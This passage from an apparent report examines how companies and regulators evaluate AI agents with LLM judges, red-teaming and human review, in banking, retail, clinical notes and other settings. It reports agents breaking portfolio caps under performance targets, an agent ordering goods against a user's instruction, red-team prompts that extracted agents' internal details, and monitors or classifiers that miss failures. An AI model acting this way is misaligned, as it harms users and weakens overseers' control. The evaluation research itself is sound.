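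Human labels give some reason to doubt the judge's notes. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found a defect in 15 conversations and the other in 9. Both flagged the same 8, so together they flagged 16, or 20% of the sample. The judge wrote notes on 125 of the full set of 220 conversations, or 57%. If the sample is typical of the full set, the annotators would have found a defect in about 44 conversations, and at least 81 of the judge's notes would be on conversations in which neither annotator saw anything wrong.

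Some of those notes could still be right, because the annotators missed things too. They agreed on 90% of conversations, but their kappa was only 0.61, and in 7 of their 8 disagreements one had overlooked a real defect. The study therefore doesn't settle whether Lumivate's judge is accurate but ignored, or flags far too much. This matters for the remedy, because more than half of the conversations would fail if the company let every note block a release.

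The other limits mostly concern how far the figures apply elsewhere. Lumivate was studying its own product, and a single analyst reviewed the batch with 23 defects. With so few cases, the true catch rates could be as high as 55% in the first batch and 14% in the second. The scenarios deliberately included many complicated requests, such as changes to dietary needs, so errors that span several messages are probably more common in the test than with real customers.

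It is also unclear how much of the review people did. In a third batch of 160 conversations, reviewers, one per scenario, raised 147 suspected problems, and a second reviewer, "prompted" to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. The word "prompted" suggests that language models may have done some of this work.

None of this weakens the finding about the gate. The gate would have shown no failures however badly the agent handled orders, so the dashboard's count of zero failures in 220 conversations was not evidence that the agent performed well, and no statistical correction can recover the true error rate from it.

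### Prometeia's advice to banks

Banks have more experience than most companies in checking automated decisions. In July 2026, Payzun and colleagues set out what a bank should ask for before approving a language-model application. They work for the consultancy Prometeia and have validated such applications in financial institutions. They want language-model judges used as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth".

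The evaluators would begin by classifying what the agent can do. An assistant that only looks up documents needs less scrutiny than an agent that updates records. For an agent that updates records, they should examine the choice of tools, the values passed to them, the agent's permissions, any side effects, how it handled tool failures, and whether it escalated uncertain cases. They should also rerun tasks with one component changed, such as fixed tool results or a different model, to find the source of an error. A weak model might need replacing, while an agent with too much access needs tighter permissions.

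For agents that take high-impact actions, Payzun and colleagues recommend human review, release to a small share of cases, and a period in shadow mode, where the agent works on real cases but its decisions don't take effect. Shadow mode could also help a bank test its judge. If staff handle the same cases without seeing the agent's work, the bank can compare their decisions with the judge's verdicts.

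The judge needs written criteria, a fixed version and fixed settings. Mohammadi's judge flagged far fewer faulty runs after a software update. A bank that tracked only the number of flags would have mistaken this drop for an improvement in its agent.

Payzun and colleagues also suggest using several different judges and sending cases to an expert when the judges disagree. This will catch some errors but not those that every judge misses, a risk they acknowledge.

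Payzun and colleagues also propose calibrating judges against human-rated examples. How much a bank learns from this depends on how many of the examples are faulty. If 1% of its runs contain an error, a random sample of 100 will include about one faulty run, which is far too few to estimate recall. But they warn that averages can hide rare but severe failures, and ask for results by category along with the worst individual cases.

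This is sensible advice from one experienced consultancy, but the paper contains no measurements, including of how many errors banks' judges catch.

### Practice at BNY and DBS

Public accounts of what banks do are much less detailed. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives an example from the American bank BNY. A fund manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that hasn't settled. An agent reads the email, finds the records and drafts a reply, and a human manager reviews the draft before it goes out.

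In this example, a person makes the final check. That is safer than letting the agent reply alone, but physicians in a similar arrangement missed most of the errors in the AI-written drafts they reviewed. BNY's managers may do better because they can look up the transfer, though the account includes no figure for how many faulty drafts they stop.

PYMNTS also reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. That suggests the bank is closing cases faster, but it doesn't show whether the bank is closing them correctly. The description of the human review comes from a case study by Microsoft, which sells AI products and has an interest in a favourable account. PYMNTS also reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, turned its best bankers' know-how into software, and that neither DBS nor BNY lets its agents act without restrictions.

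No bank appears to have published the recall of a judge that grades its agents, though banks may well measure it privately. The best figures on judges in finance currently come from researchers' tests on other tasks.

### Supervisory guidance

Supervisors could require banks to make such measurements. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the main US guidance on checking models, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that the new guidance covers validation, monitoring and governance but excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly.

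The guidance therefore does not cover agents or language-model judges. It also excludes simple rule-based checks, because the agencies define a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. Oddly, the guidance could cover Advani's classifier, which predicts false success from word counts, but not a language model doing the same job.

The guidance isn't enforceable, so a bank can't face criticism just for departing from it. KPMG (2026) notes that examiners can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

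The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses the title phrase for AI in general, not for systems more capable than people. It advises examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow. The technology's sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

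Two points in the framework bear on judges, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The first distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can intervene. A judge that approves payments by itself would provide neither kind of human control. A judge that flags runs for a person could support the second kind if the flags arrive early enough and someone reads them, conditions that Lumivate's notes would not have met.

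Second, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A judge's overall accuracy reflects only average performance. To learn about the rare events, a bank would have to measure recall separately, preferably for each type of error.

Like the April guidance, the framework is not binding. Other American supervisors are producing similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

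In the European Union, the AI Act bases a system's obligations on its purpose and possible impact. Payzun and colleagues explain that an internal assistant and one that helps assess creditworthiness may face different obligations even if they use the same model. They advise banks to prepare evidence on logging, human oversight, escalation and retesting after changes. A provisional agreement in May 2026 would delay some of the obligations for high-risk systems.

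Singapore has gone further in writing general rules for finance, but they are not yet in effect. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Institutions should meet the first parts by October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. MAS expects them to make boards and senior managers clearly responsible for AI risks. *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that MAS expects institutions to manage those risks throughout a system's life.

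Institutions will also be accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys both its agent and its judge from a supplier would therefore need to do more than pass on the supplier's accuracy figures.

More specific rules for agents may follow. In July 2026 MAS proposed safeguards under which financial agents could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, as reported in CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). It plans to consult the industry again in 2027. AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) reports that its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has told consumers not to give agents these details because there are too few safeguards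 to keep such agents within their users' instructions.

None of the American or Singaporean documents currently requires a bank to find out how many errors its judge misses. A bank could follow the OCC's framework closely and still have only an agreement figure for its judge.

### When the evidence is split between companies

A record of an actual loss would be useful if it included the agent's run, the judge's verdict and what happened next. Even if each company keeps good records, there may be no single company that has all three. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the problem, in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway.

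The agent's provider recorded the instruction not to buy, the retailer recorded an order from the user's account, and the payment service recorded the charge. All three records may be accurate. The retailer's system accepted the order because the agent presented a valid login token, which the user might have approved weeks earlier for other purchases.

A judge run by the agent's provider could catch this error by comparing the instruction with the agent's tool calls. A judge run by the retailer or the payment service could not, because an order against the user's wishes would look exactly like one the user wanted.

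A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Fortune points out that it would not expressly require companies to link those records from the user's request to the final payment. Without that link, a bank that receives a disputed charge would have to ask the agent's provider what the customer said.

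## Red-teaming compared with grading ordinary runs

A company can estimate how often its agent fails by grading a random sample of ordinary runs, but this can only find errors that occur in those runs. In red-teaming, the company looks for ways the agent can fail by writing requests it expects the agent to handle badly. A red team that finds one way to get an unauthorised refund has succeeded, even if no customer ever tries it.

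The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies flexibility as the main advantage of red-teaming, because the team can adapt its tests to the system. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. The results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

### Why a failure rate on hard cases is not a rate for live traffic

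Suppose a red team writes 200 difficult requests for the refund desk, such as orders with two discount codes or customers who change their story halfway through, and the agent gets 60 wrong, a failure rate of 30%. The failure rate on live traffic depends on two figures the exercise didn't measure: the share *h* of live requests that resemble the difficult ones, and the failure rate *e* on all the others.

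overall failure rate = 0.30*h* + *e*(1 − *h*)

| Live requests like the hard cases (*h*) | Failure rate on the others (*e*) | Overall failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2% | 4.8% |

All three rows are consistent with the same red-team result. The formula also assumes that the agent fails on 30% of the live requests that resemble the hard ones. That rate is probably too high, because red teams tend to keep the requests that made the agent fail and drop the rest.

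Grading 500 randomly chosen runs would avoid this problem. If five of them contained an error, the company could estimate the overall error rate at between about 0.3% and 2.3%, whatever the mix of requests. But if one request in 10,000 triggers a particular failure, the sample has only a 5% chance of including such a request, while a red team might find the failure in an afternoon.

A clean red-team result is just as hard to carry over to live traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a test in which no prompt causes harm puts no upper limit on harm in live use unless there is some reason to think the test prompts resemble live ones. All the harm could come from requests that the test barely covers. Kaur also objects to counting each of a red-teamer's messages as a separate test, because an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the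 last reply, has run one trial.

A clean trial is good evidence only if the red team is much more likely to find a problem in an unsafe agent than in an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean trial cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, a clean trial cuts the odds by only a third. A company can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by giving the red team an agent with a known flaw, much as it can test a judge by planting errors.

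In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used data from several ChatGPT releases to test whether hard prompts predict live behaviour. The first test set contained hard prompts, taken from real use, that had made earlier models misbehave. For the second, they cut off ordinary conversations with the previous model after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They then used each set to predict whether various kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after release. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ordinary conversations gave the right direction 92% of the time and the hard prompts 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

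Predicting the actual rates was harder. The typical forecast from ordinary conversations was off by a factor of 1.5, but one was 21 times too low, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. A GPT-5 grader labelled both the test replies and the live ones, so if it always misses some kind of misbehaviour, both sets of figures will omit it and the forecast will still look accurate.

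In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages, and still recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer.

### Choosing tests to estimate a rate or to find failures

A company that can't afford to run all its tests faces the same choice. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared ways of picking a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks. They had every agent's result on every task, so they could check how closely an agent's success rate on each subset matched its overall rate, and how many of the agent's failures the subset included.

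One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for which they had results from 13 agents. The table compares three of their methods at budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of the tasks. "Categories" means grouping the tasks by features such as software project and description length, then taking one task from each group in turn. "Judged difficulty" means that Claude Sonnet 5 rated the task descriptions on five aspects of difficulty before any agent ran, and the hardest tasks came first. The figures are medians over the 13 agents. Running the full benchmark costs about $225 per agent.

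| Tasks run | Selection method | Cost | Failures found | Error in success rate (points) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | Random | $23 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 50 | Categories | $23 | 13 | 3.2 |
| 50 | Judged difficulty | $42 | 29 | 30.8 |
| 100 | Random | $45 | 27 | 3.3 |
| 100 | Categories | $47 | 29 | 1.8 |
| 100 | Judged difficulty | $80 | 53 | 25.8 |
| 250 | Random | $113 | 69 | 1.6 |
| 250 | Categories | $118 | 79 | 2.8 |
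| 250 | Judged difficulty | $153 | 94 | 11.2 |

Selecting 100 tasks by judged difficulty found nearly twice as many failures as selecting 100 at random. But the typical agent failed 53% of the tasks selected for difficulty and only 27% of the full benchmark, so a developer who took 53% as the agent's overall failure rate would overestimate it by about a factor of two.

Selection by category did better than random selection at the two smaller budgets, and at the 20% budget it gave the most accurate estimates on five of the ten benchmarks. But it isn't a safe default, because on a set of programming-contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. This is probably because it gives a small category as many places as a large one. Random selection was not the most accurate method on any benchmark, but it ranked above all six methods based on difficulty. Its margin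 of error can also be calculated in advance, which is a strong reason to prefer it for a company that has to defend its estimate to a regulator.

The advantage of selecting tasks by judged difficulty is also smaller when measured in money rather than number of tasks, because agents use more computing time on hard tasks. At the 20% budget, each failure cost about $1.51 to find by judged difficulty and $1.64 by random selection. The difficulty ratings cost about another $8, which cancels the saving for the first agent tested, but developers can reuse them for later agents. The greater benefit is to the people who diagnose the failures, who have fewer successful runs to read.

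The airline tasks in τ-bench are more like the refund desk. Ten of these tasks chosen by judged difficulty included a median of 8 failures, compared with 5.9 for ten chosen at random.

### Agents under financial pressure

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) presents EconSafeBench, a set of 828 hard cases for agents that make economic decisions. In each case, an agent manages a portfolio, quotes market prices, advises customers and assesses credit, sets wages, or sets prices on an online platform. The researchers specified the agent's role, its goal and the rule it might break. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the cases, Gemini 3 Pro scored them against a checklist, and the researchers reviewed those that passed.

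The pressure to break the rule comes from one of three sources. In some cases, the user asks the agent to break it. In others, the user's request is legitimate, but another character, such as a manager, pushes the agent to break the rule. In the rest, nobody asks for a violation, but the agent has a performance target that is easier to meet by breaking the rule.

In most cases, code decides whether the agent did wrong, rather than a judge or the balance of a simulated account. The code compares the values in the agent's tool calls with a limit, such as a legal minimum wage or a cap on how much of a portfolio can be in one asset. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides only whether the agent left out something it should have disclosed, played down bad news with soft wording, or used customer data without permission. At least half of the cases involve none of these.

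The eight agents broke the rule in 8.5% (GLM-5) to 40.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) of the cases in which they acted. Despite the paper's title, Ling and colleagues counted broken rules rather than losses, and they give no figure for the share of runs that caused financial harm. The cases were also designed to tempt the agent, so these rates have the same limitation as the 30% at the refund desk.

When the user asked the agent to exceed the cap on portfolio positions, all eight agents refused every time. When nobody asked and the agent only had a target for returns, two agents exceeded the cap in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%. A red team that only sent improper requests would have concluded that these agents respect the cap.

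Grading ordinary runs can miss the same problem. In a longer test, agents managed portfolios for 30 periods, with a target that rose every ten periods. No agent broke the cap in the first ten. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate was 87.5%, while agents in a comparison group with a fixed target never broke the cap. A random sample from the first ten periods would have correctly put the rate for those periods at zero, but the company would have needed a new estimate as soon as it raised the target.

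The judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 92 decisions, with a kappa of 0.66. Eight of the ten disagreements were about soft wording, where the judge tended to miss violations, so the reported rates for this kind of deception are probably too low.

### How a judge's errors distort a red-team score

Many red-team scores depend much more heavily on a judge. If *b* is the true failure rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

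reported failure rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

The refund desk's judge has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On live traffic, where 1% of runs are faulty, it flags 2.6%, overstating the failure rate. If its recall and false-alarm rate are the same on the red team's 200 requests, of which the agent got 60 wrong, it flags about 39, for a failure rate of 19% instead of 30%. Its missed failures and false alarms cancel out when the true failure rate is about 4.8%, so it overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

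False alarms matter more when a red team repeats a request many times and counts it as a success if the judge flags any attempt. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 2%, an agent that never fails has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 independent attempts. A red team also generates unusual text, which can cause a judge to miss real errors or flag errors that aren't there.

The best checks against human labels come from tests in which red teams try to get harmful answers from chat models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of them (4.6%) as harmful. The reported rates in the table are calculated from the misses and false alarms of four evaluators: a search for refusal phrases and three trained classifiers.

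| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Other responses flagged, of 992 | Reported success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three quarters of the harmful responses, but its reported rate is only one point above the human figure because it wrongly flagged about as many harmless ones. A developer who used its flags to find and fix failures would mostly be reading harmless responses. GPT-4o, given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer, came closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. Those labels are one person's opinion of what counts as harmful, and some of the disagreements reflect different views of harm rather than mistakes.

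The choice of evaluator can also change which model looks safer. Human labels showed little difference between the two models that Wan and colleagues tested, but the HarmBench classifier rated one model as more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation rated the other as more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a larger reversal in earlier work. A rule-based check gave attack success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

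*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse performance, based on 6,642 human labels. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. That probably understates how well judges do in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also means the labels can't be used to measure how many harmful responses the flagging judge missed.

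In one of the paper's comparisons, the red-teaming method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed. At the refund desk, it would lower the red team's 19% to 18%, further from the true 30%.

There is less evidence on agents. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of cooperating agents, compares a judge's verdicts with human labels on 140 logs. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89%. It was 100% for two types of attack but 75% where agents contradicted each other. These scores are better than most for chat models, but the 140 logs cover six types of attack, so the score for each type is based on few cases.

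### What each method finds on the same system

Few studies apply even two of these methods to the same agent. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only one to use red-teaming, human review and model grading together. It tested two Amazon agents that answer questions about supply chains by writing database queries.

An expert on each agent labelled its runs, 72 in total, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same runs. By the final labels, 33 runs contained a failure. When given the full record, the judge caught 30 of these and wrongly flagged 4 of the 39 correct runs. When given only the text of the answer and some added context, it caught 29 but wrongly flagged 19 correct runs.

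The human reviewers originally passed nine of the faulty runs, about a quarter of the total, and relabelled them after an automatic check flagged them. In five, the agent had used the wrong filter in a query that still returned the right data. In the other four, it had misread a statistic and called a biased forecast well calibrated, and the reviewer, who didn't know the statistic well, accepted this. Any failures that both the reviewers and the automatic checks missed are still labelled as correct.

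The researchers then generated 40 new ordinary questions, which exposed nine failures the developers hadn't known about, and 90 new red-team prompts, which exposed 15. No failure appeared in both groups. The ordinary questions mostly revealed faulty queries, while the red-team prompts got the agents to disclose table names, storage locations and parts of their instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the failures differed partly because the two sets of prompts were designed to test different things. An expert rejected 21% of the red-team flags as false alarms, compared with 6% of those from the ordinary questions.

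People and judges can also disagree about what a safe action is. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), people scored telecom agents' handling of irreversible actions at about 0.8 to 1.0, while judges scored it at only about 0.15 to 0.25. One likely reason is that a judge may treat handing a risky request to a human as an unfinished task, even though it is the right thing to do. For retail agents, whether people scored higher or lower than the judges depended in at least one case on which person did the scoring, so the human scores are not a firm standard there.

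No study appears to have compared how many of an agent's failures human and automated red teams find. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that automation provides broader coverage but lacks the context to recognise real-world harms. *Catching One in Five* compares human review with automatic checks on Lumivate's ordering agent but does not include red-teaming.

In one of the new failures at Amazon that the researchers rated highly severe, the agent's query used an expression the database didn't support to get the last character of a product code. The database returned nothing, and the agent told the user there was no data. None of the 72 labelled runs had triggered this bug, although an ordinary question was enough to expose it. Now that the developers know the faulty expression, they can search the agent's past queries for it and count how often it occurred,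 without a judge or a red team.

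## What improves error detection and what only changes the number of flags

Two changes to a judge can raise its recall equally but have very different results. The refund desk's judge catches 60% of errors and flags 2% of correct runs. A developer could raise its recall to 85% by instructing it to flag a run at the slightest sign of an error, or by making it better at distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones.

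| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct runs flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 60% | 2% | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Quicker to flag | 85% | 10% | 85 | 990 | 8% |
| Better at telling runs apart | 85% | 2% | 85 | 198 | 30% |

On a plot of recall (vertical) against false alarms (horizontal), the two new points are at the same height, but the first is five times as far to the right. A judge flags a run when its suspicion score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the judge's point up and to the right along a curve, and raising it moves the point back. A judge that ranks runs better has a higher curve, and AUROC is the area under that curve. The 10% in the table assumes that the suspicion scores of faulty and correct runs follow two bell curves of equal width.

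If a new prompt raises both recall and false alarms, the fair comparison is with the old judge at a lower flagging threshold. Many popular improvements look much smaller in that comparison.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested most of the usual changes on one task. They made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs, the copy omits a fact from the consultation, such as a drug allergy. In the other 202, it adds or alters a fact. The main judge, a GPT-family model with reasoning switched off, read the transcript and one note at a time.

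Researchers tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of notes, one correct and one with an error. The versions combined three choices: whether the judge looks for missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a rating from 0 to 10, and whether it is asked once or eight times. Each version's score was the share of pairs in which it rated the faulty note worse than the correct one, with ties counting half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

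A hospital has no correct version of a note to compare it with, so the flag rates on single notes matter more. In the table below, rows two to four each add one change to the row above.

| Judge | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looks for unsupported statements, yes or no, asked once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also looks for missing information | 40.3% | 31.8% |
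| Gives a score instead of yes or no | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each in a separate call | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts within one call, with reasoning on | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking the judge about missing information quadrupled the share of faulty notes it flagged but nearly quadrupled the false alarms. On the physician-labelled texts from the same study, the same question raised the flag rate by 9 percentage points for faulty texts and 20 for error-free ones, while AUROC stayed at about 0.8.

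Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the judge's mistakes. One rewritten prompt seemed to gain 5 points on the notes used to select it, but did slightly worse than the original on new notes. A prompt for judging whole notes gained 0.004 on new notes, far less than the variation between runs.

Rewording did help in one case. Telling a judge already in commercial use to report omissions raised the share of faulty notes it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The judge got better at distinguishing faulty notes from correct ones, but its false-alarm rate was still too high for most uses.

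### Listing the facts first

The two methods that worked best both replace the question "is anything missing?" with a series of narrower ones. In the first, one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes doubtful entries and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks the note for each remaining fact (about 38 per consultation). The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

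An omission leaves the judge no text to find fault with, so a question about a penicillin allergy helps by giving it something specific to check. The list of facts alone produces only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its success at ranking the pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

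Averaging the verdicts on individual facts into one score can lose the gain in detection, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. With the threshold set to give 2.1% false alarms, the averaged score caught 7.6% of the faulty notes in a held-out set. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

The second method used GEPA's winning prompt, which told the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. With reasoning off, the judge flagged 23.0% of faulty notes and 21.9% of correct ones, barely distinguishing them, because it had no room to carry out the instruction. With reasoning on, the same prompt led it to flag 36.9% of faulty notes and 6.2% of correct ones, at about a tenth of the first method's cost when there is one note per consultation.

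Changing the model helped too. A Gemini judge with an ordinary scoring prompt caught about 20% of the notes with missing facts, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%. This was close to the first method's result with the GPT judge. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the model itself.

The researchers built their test by listing the facts in each transcript, so a method that does the same may have an advantage. But a fact-checking method with separately written prompts ranked the pairs just as well, so such an advantage is less likely to explain the results.

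Both methods still miss most omissions, which is a more serious limitation. Their false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2% are also based on only 3 and 7 false alarms among 112 correct notes, so the true rates could be as high as 8% and 12%. The second method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. That rule would have flagged 44% of the real notes from commercial products in which a panel of checkers had found no error, so a hospital would need to set the threshold using its own notes.

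A skipped eligibility check is also an omission. The refund desk could ask its judge whether the agent verified the customer, read the policy and checked eligibility, instead of whether the run was acceptable. The judge could also list every claim in the reply and look for each one in the tool results. That might catch more of the invented promises that Mohammadi's judge missed, but Fox and colleagues tested only clinical notes.

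### Dividing a checklist between agents

Putting each question in its own call might help more than asking separate questions in one call. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave judges long outputs from research and coding agents and asked whether each met a written requirement. On coding runs, all six judges in this comparison did worse when a call contained four or five requirements instead of one, often by more than ten points of balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of correct items passed). On research reports, which were about a seventh as long, the number of requirements per call made little difference.

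The benefit was much less clear on short documents. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) had models review 300 synthetic credit memos of about 1,100 words each against six requirements. Either a single agent checked all six in one call, or three agents, all using the same model, checked two each. A program wrote the memos, so Liu knew which requirements each memo broke.

Some defects were plain contradictions, and others came with an explanation that made them look deliberate. For example, one memo lists the applicant's monthly income as NT$37,000 but reports that the affordability test used NT$31,700 because it excluded overtime. The test was required to use the stated income.

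The team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of these explained defects on three of the four models. On the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the single agent had already caught them all. But the team raised more false alarms on every model and used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens. The table shows recall for all types of defect, followed by the false-alarm rate. The last two rows use three separate answers from the single agent, which takes about three times as many tokens as one answer.

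| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 61% / 16.0% | 79% / 4.7% | 83% / 1.3% | 99% / 0.0% |
| Team of three | 73% / 25.4% | 83% / 7.6% | 88% / 2.5% | 99% / 1.3% |
| Flag if at least two of three answers do | 59% / 14.0% | 84% / 4.8% | 84% / 0.3% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Flag if any of three answers does | 85% / 35.1% | 96% / 17.4% | 93% / 2.9% | 100% / 0.1% |

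The team's balanced accuracy was within 2 points of the single agent's on every model, so using a team mostly increased the number of flags.

Dividing the work also created a new kind of mistake, in which an agent objected to something that another agent was responsible for checking. On Sonnet, most of the team's 15 false alarms came from the agent that checked whether the memo stated the income consistently. It objected to a sentence that added a housing allowance, which fell under another agent's requirement. Showing each agent the others' requirements cut Sonnet's false-alarm rate from 1.3% to 0.3%. On Haiku, most of the team's false alarms quoted a sentence that was defective under a different requirement, so they were less wasteful than they appear.

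Sampling the single agent three times was a better use of money than running the team, at least for the Claude models. When a requirement was flagged if any of the three answers flagged it, the single Haiku agent caught more defects than the team, with only slightly more false alarms. Taking the majority raised recall slightly and cut false alarms from about 15 to 3, out of 1,136 requirements that the memos met. If 1% of requirements were broken, Haiku's precision would rise from about 39% to 74%, though the 74% is uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms.

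Voting helped here but barely helped in the clinical study, probably because it can only remove random variation. Haiku's three answers disagreed on 11% of requirements, so voting could remove some chance errors. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain comes within three to five votes. After that, most remaining errors are ones the judge makes every time.

Replacing Haiku with Sonnet improved results more than any of these arrangements. With a single call, Sonnet caught 99% of the defects and raised no false alarms. These memos are short and every defect is a contradiction within the text, so Sonnet may not do as well on a real credit file. Still, the result suggests trying a stronger model before building a team of weaker ones.

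### When several judges make the same mistakes

A company might instead combine judges from different developers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same runs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of errors that two judges miss, the same formula gives

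share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Suppose the refund desk adds a second judge, also with 60% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, and sends a run to a reviewer if either judge flags it. The table uses the same assumed correlation between the two judges for missed errors and false alarms.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Errors both miss, of 100 | Errors at least one catches | Correct runs at least one flags |
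|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 16 | 84 | 392 |
| 0.39 | 25 | 75 | 316 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 198 |

If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, the second judge would catch 24 of the 40 errors that the first missed. With a correlation of 0.39 between their mistakes, it catches 15 and adds 118 false alarms.

The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes with the formula

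effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

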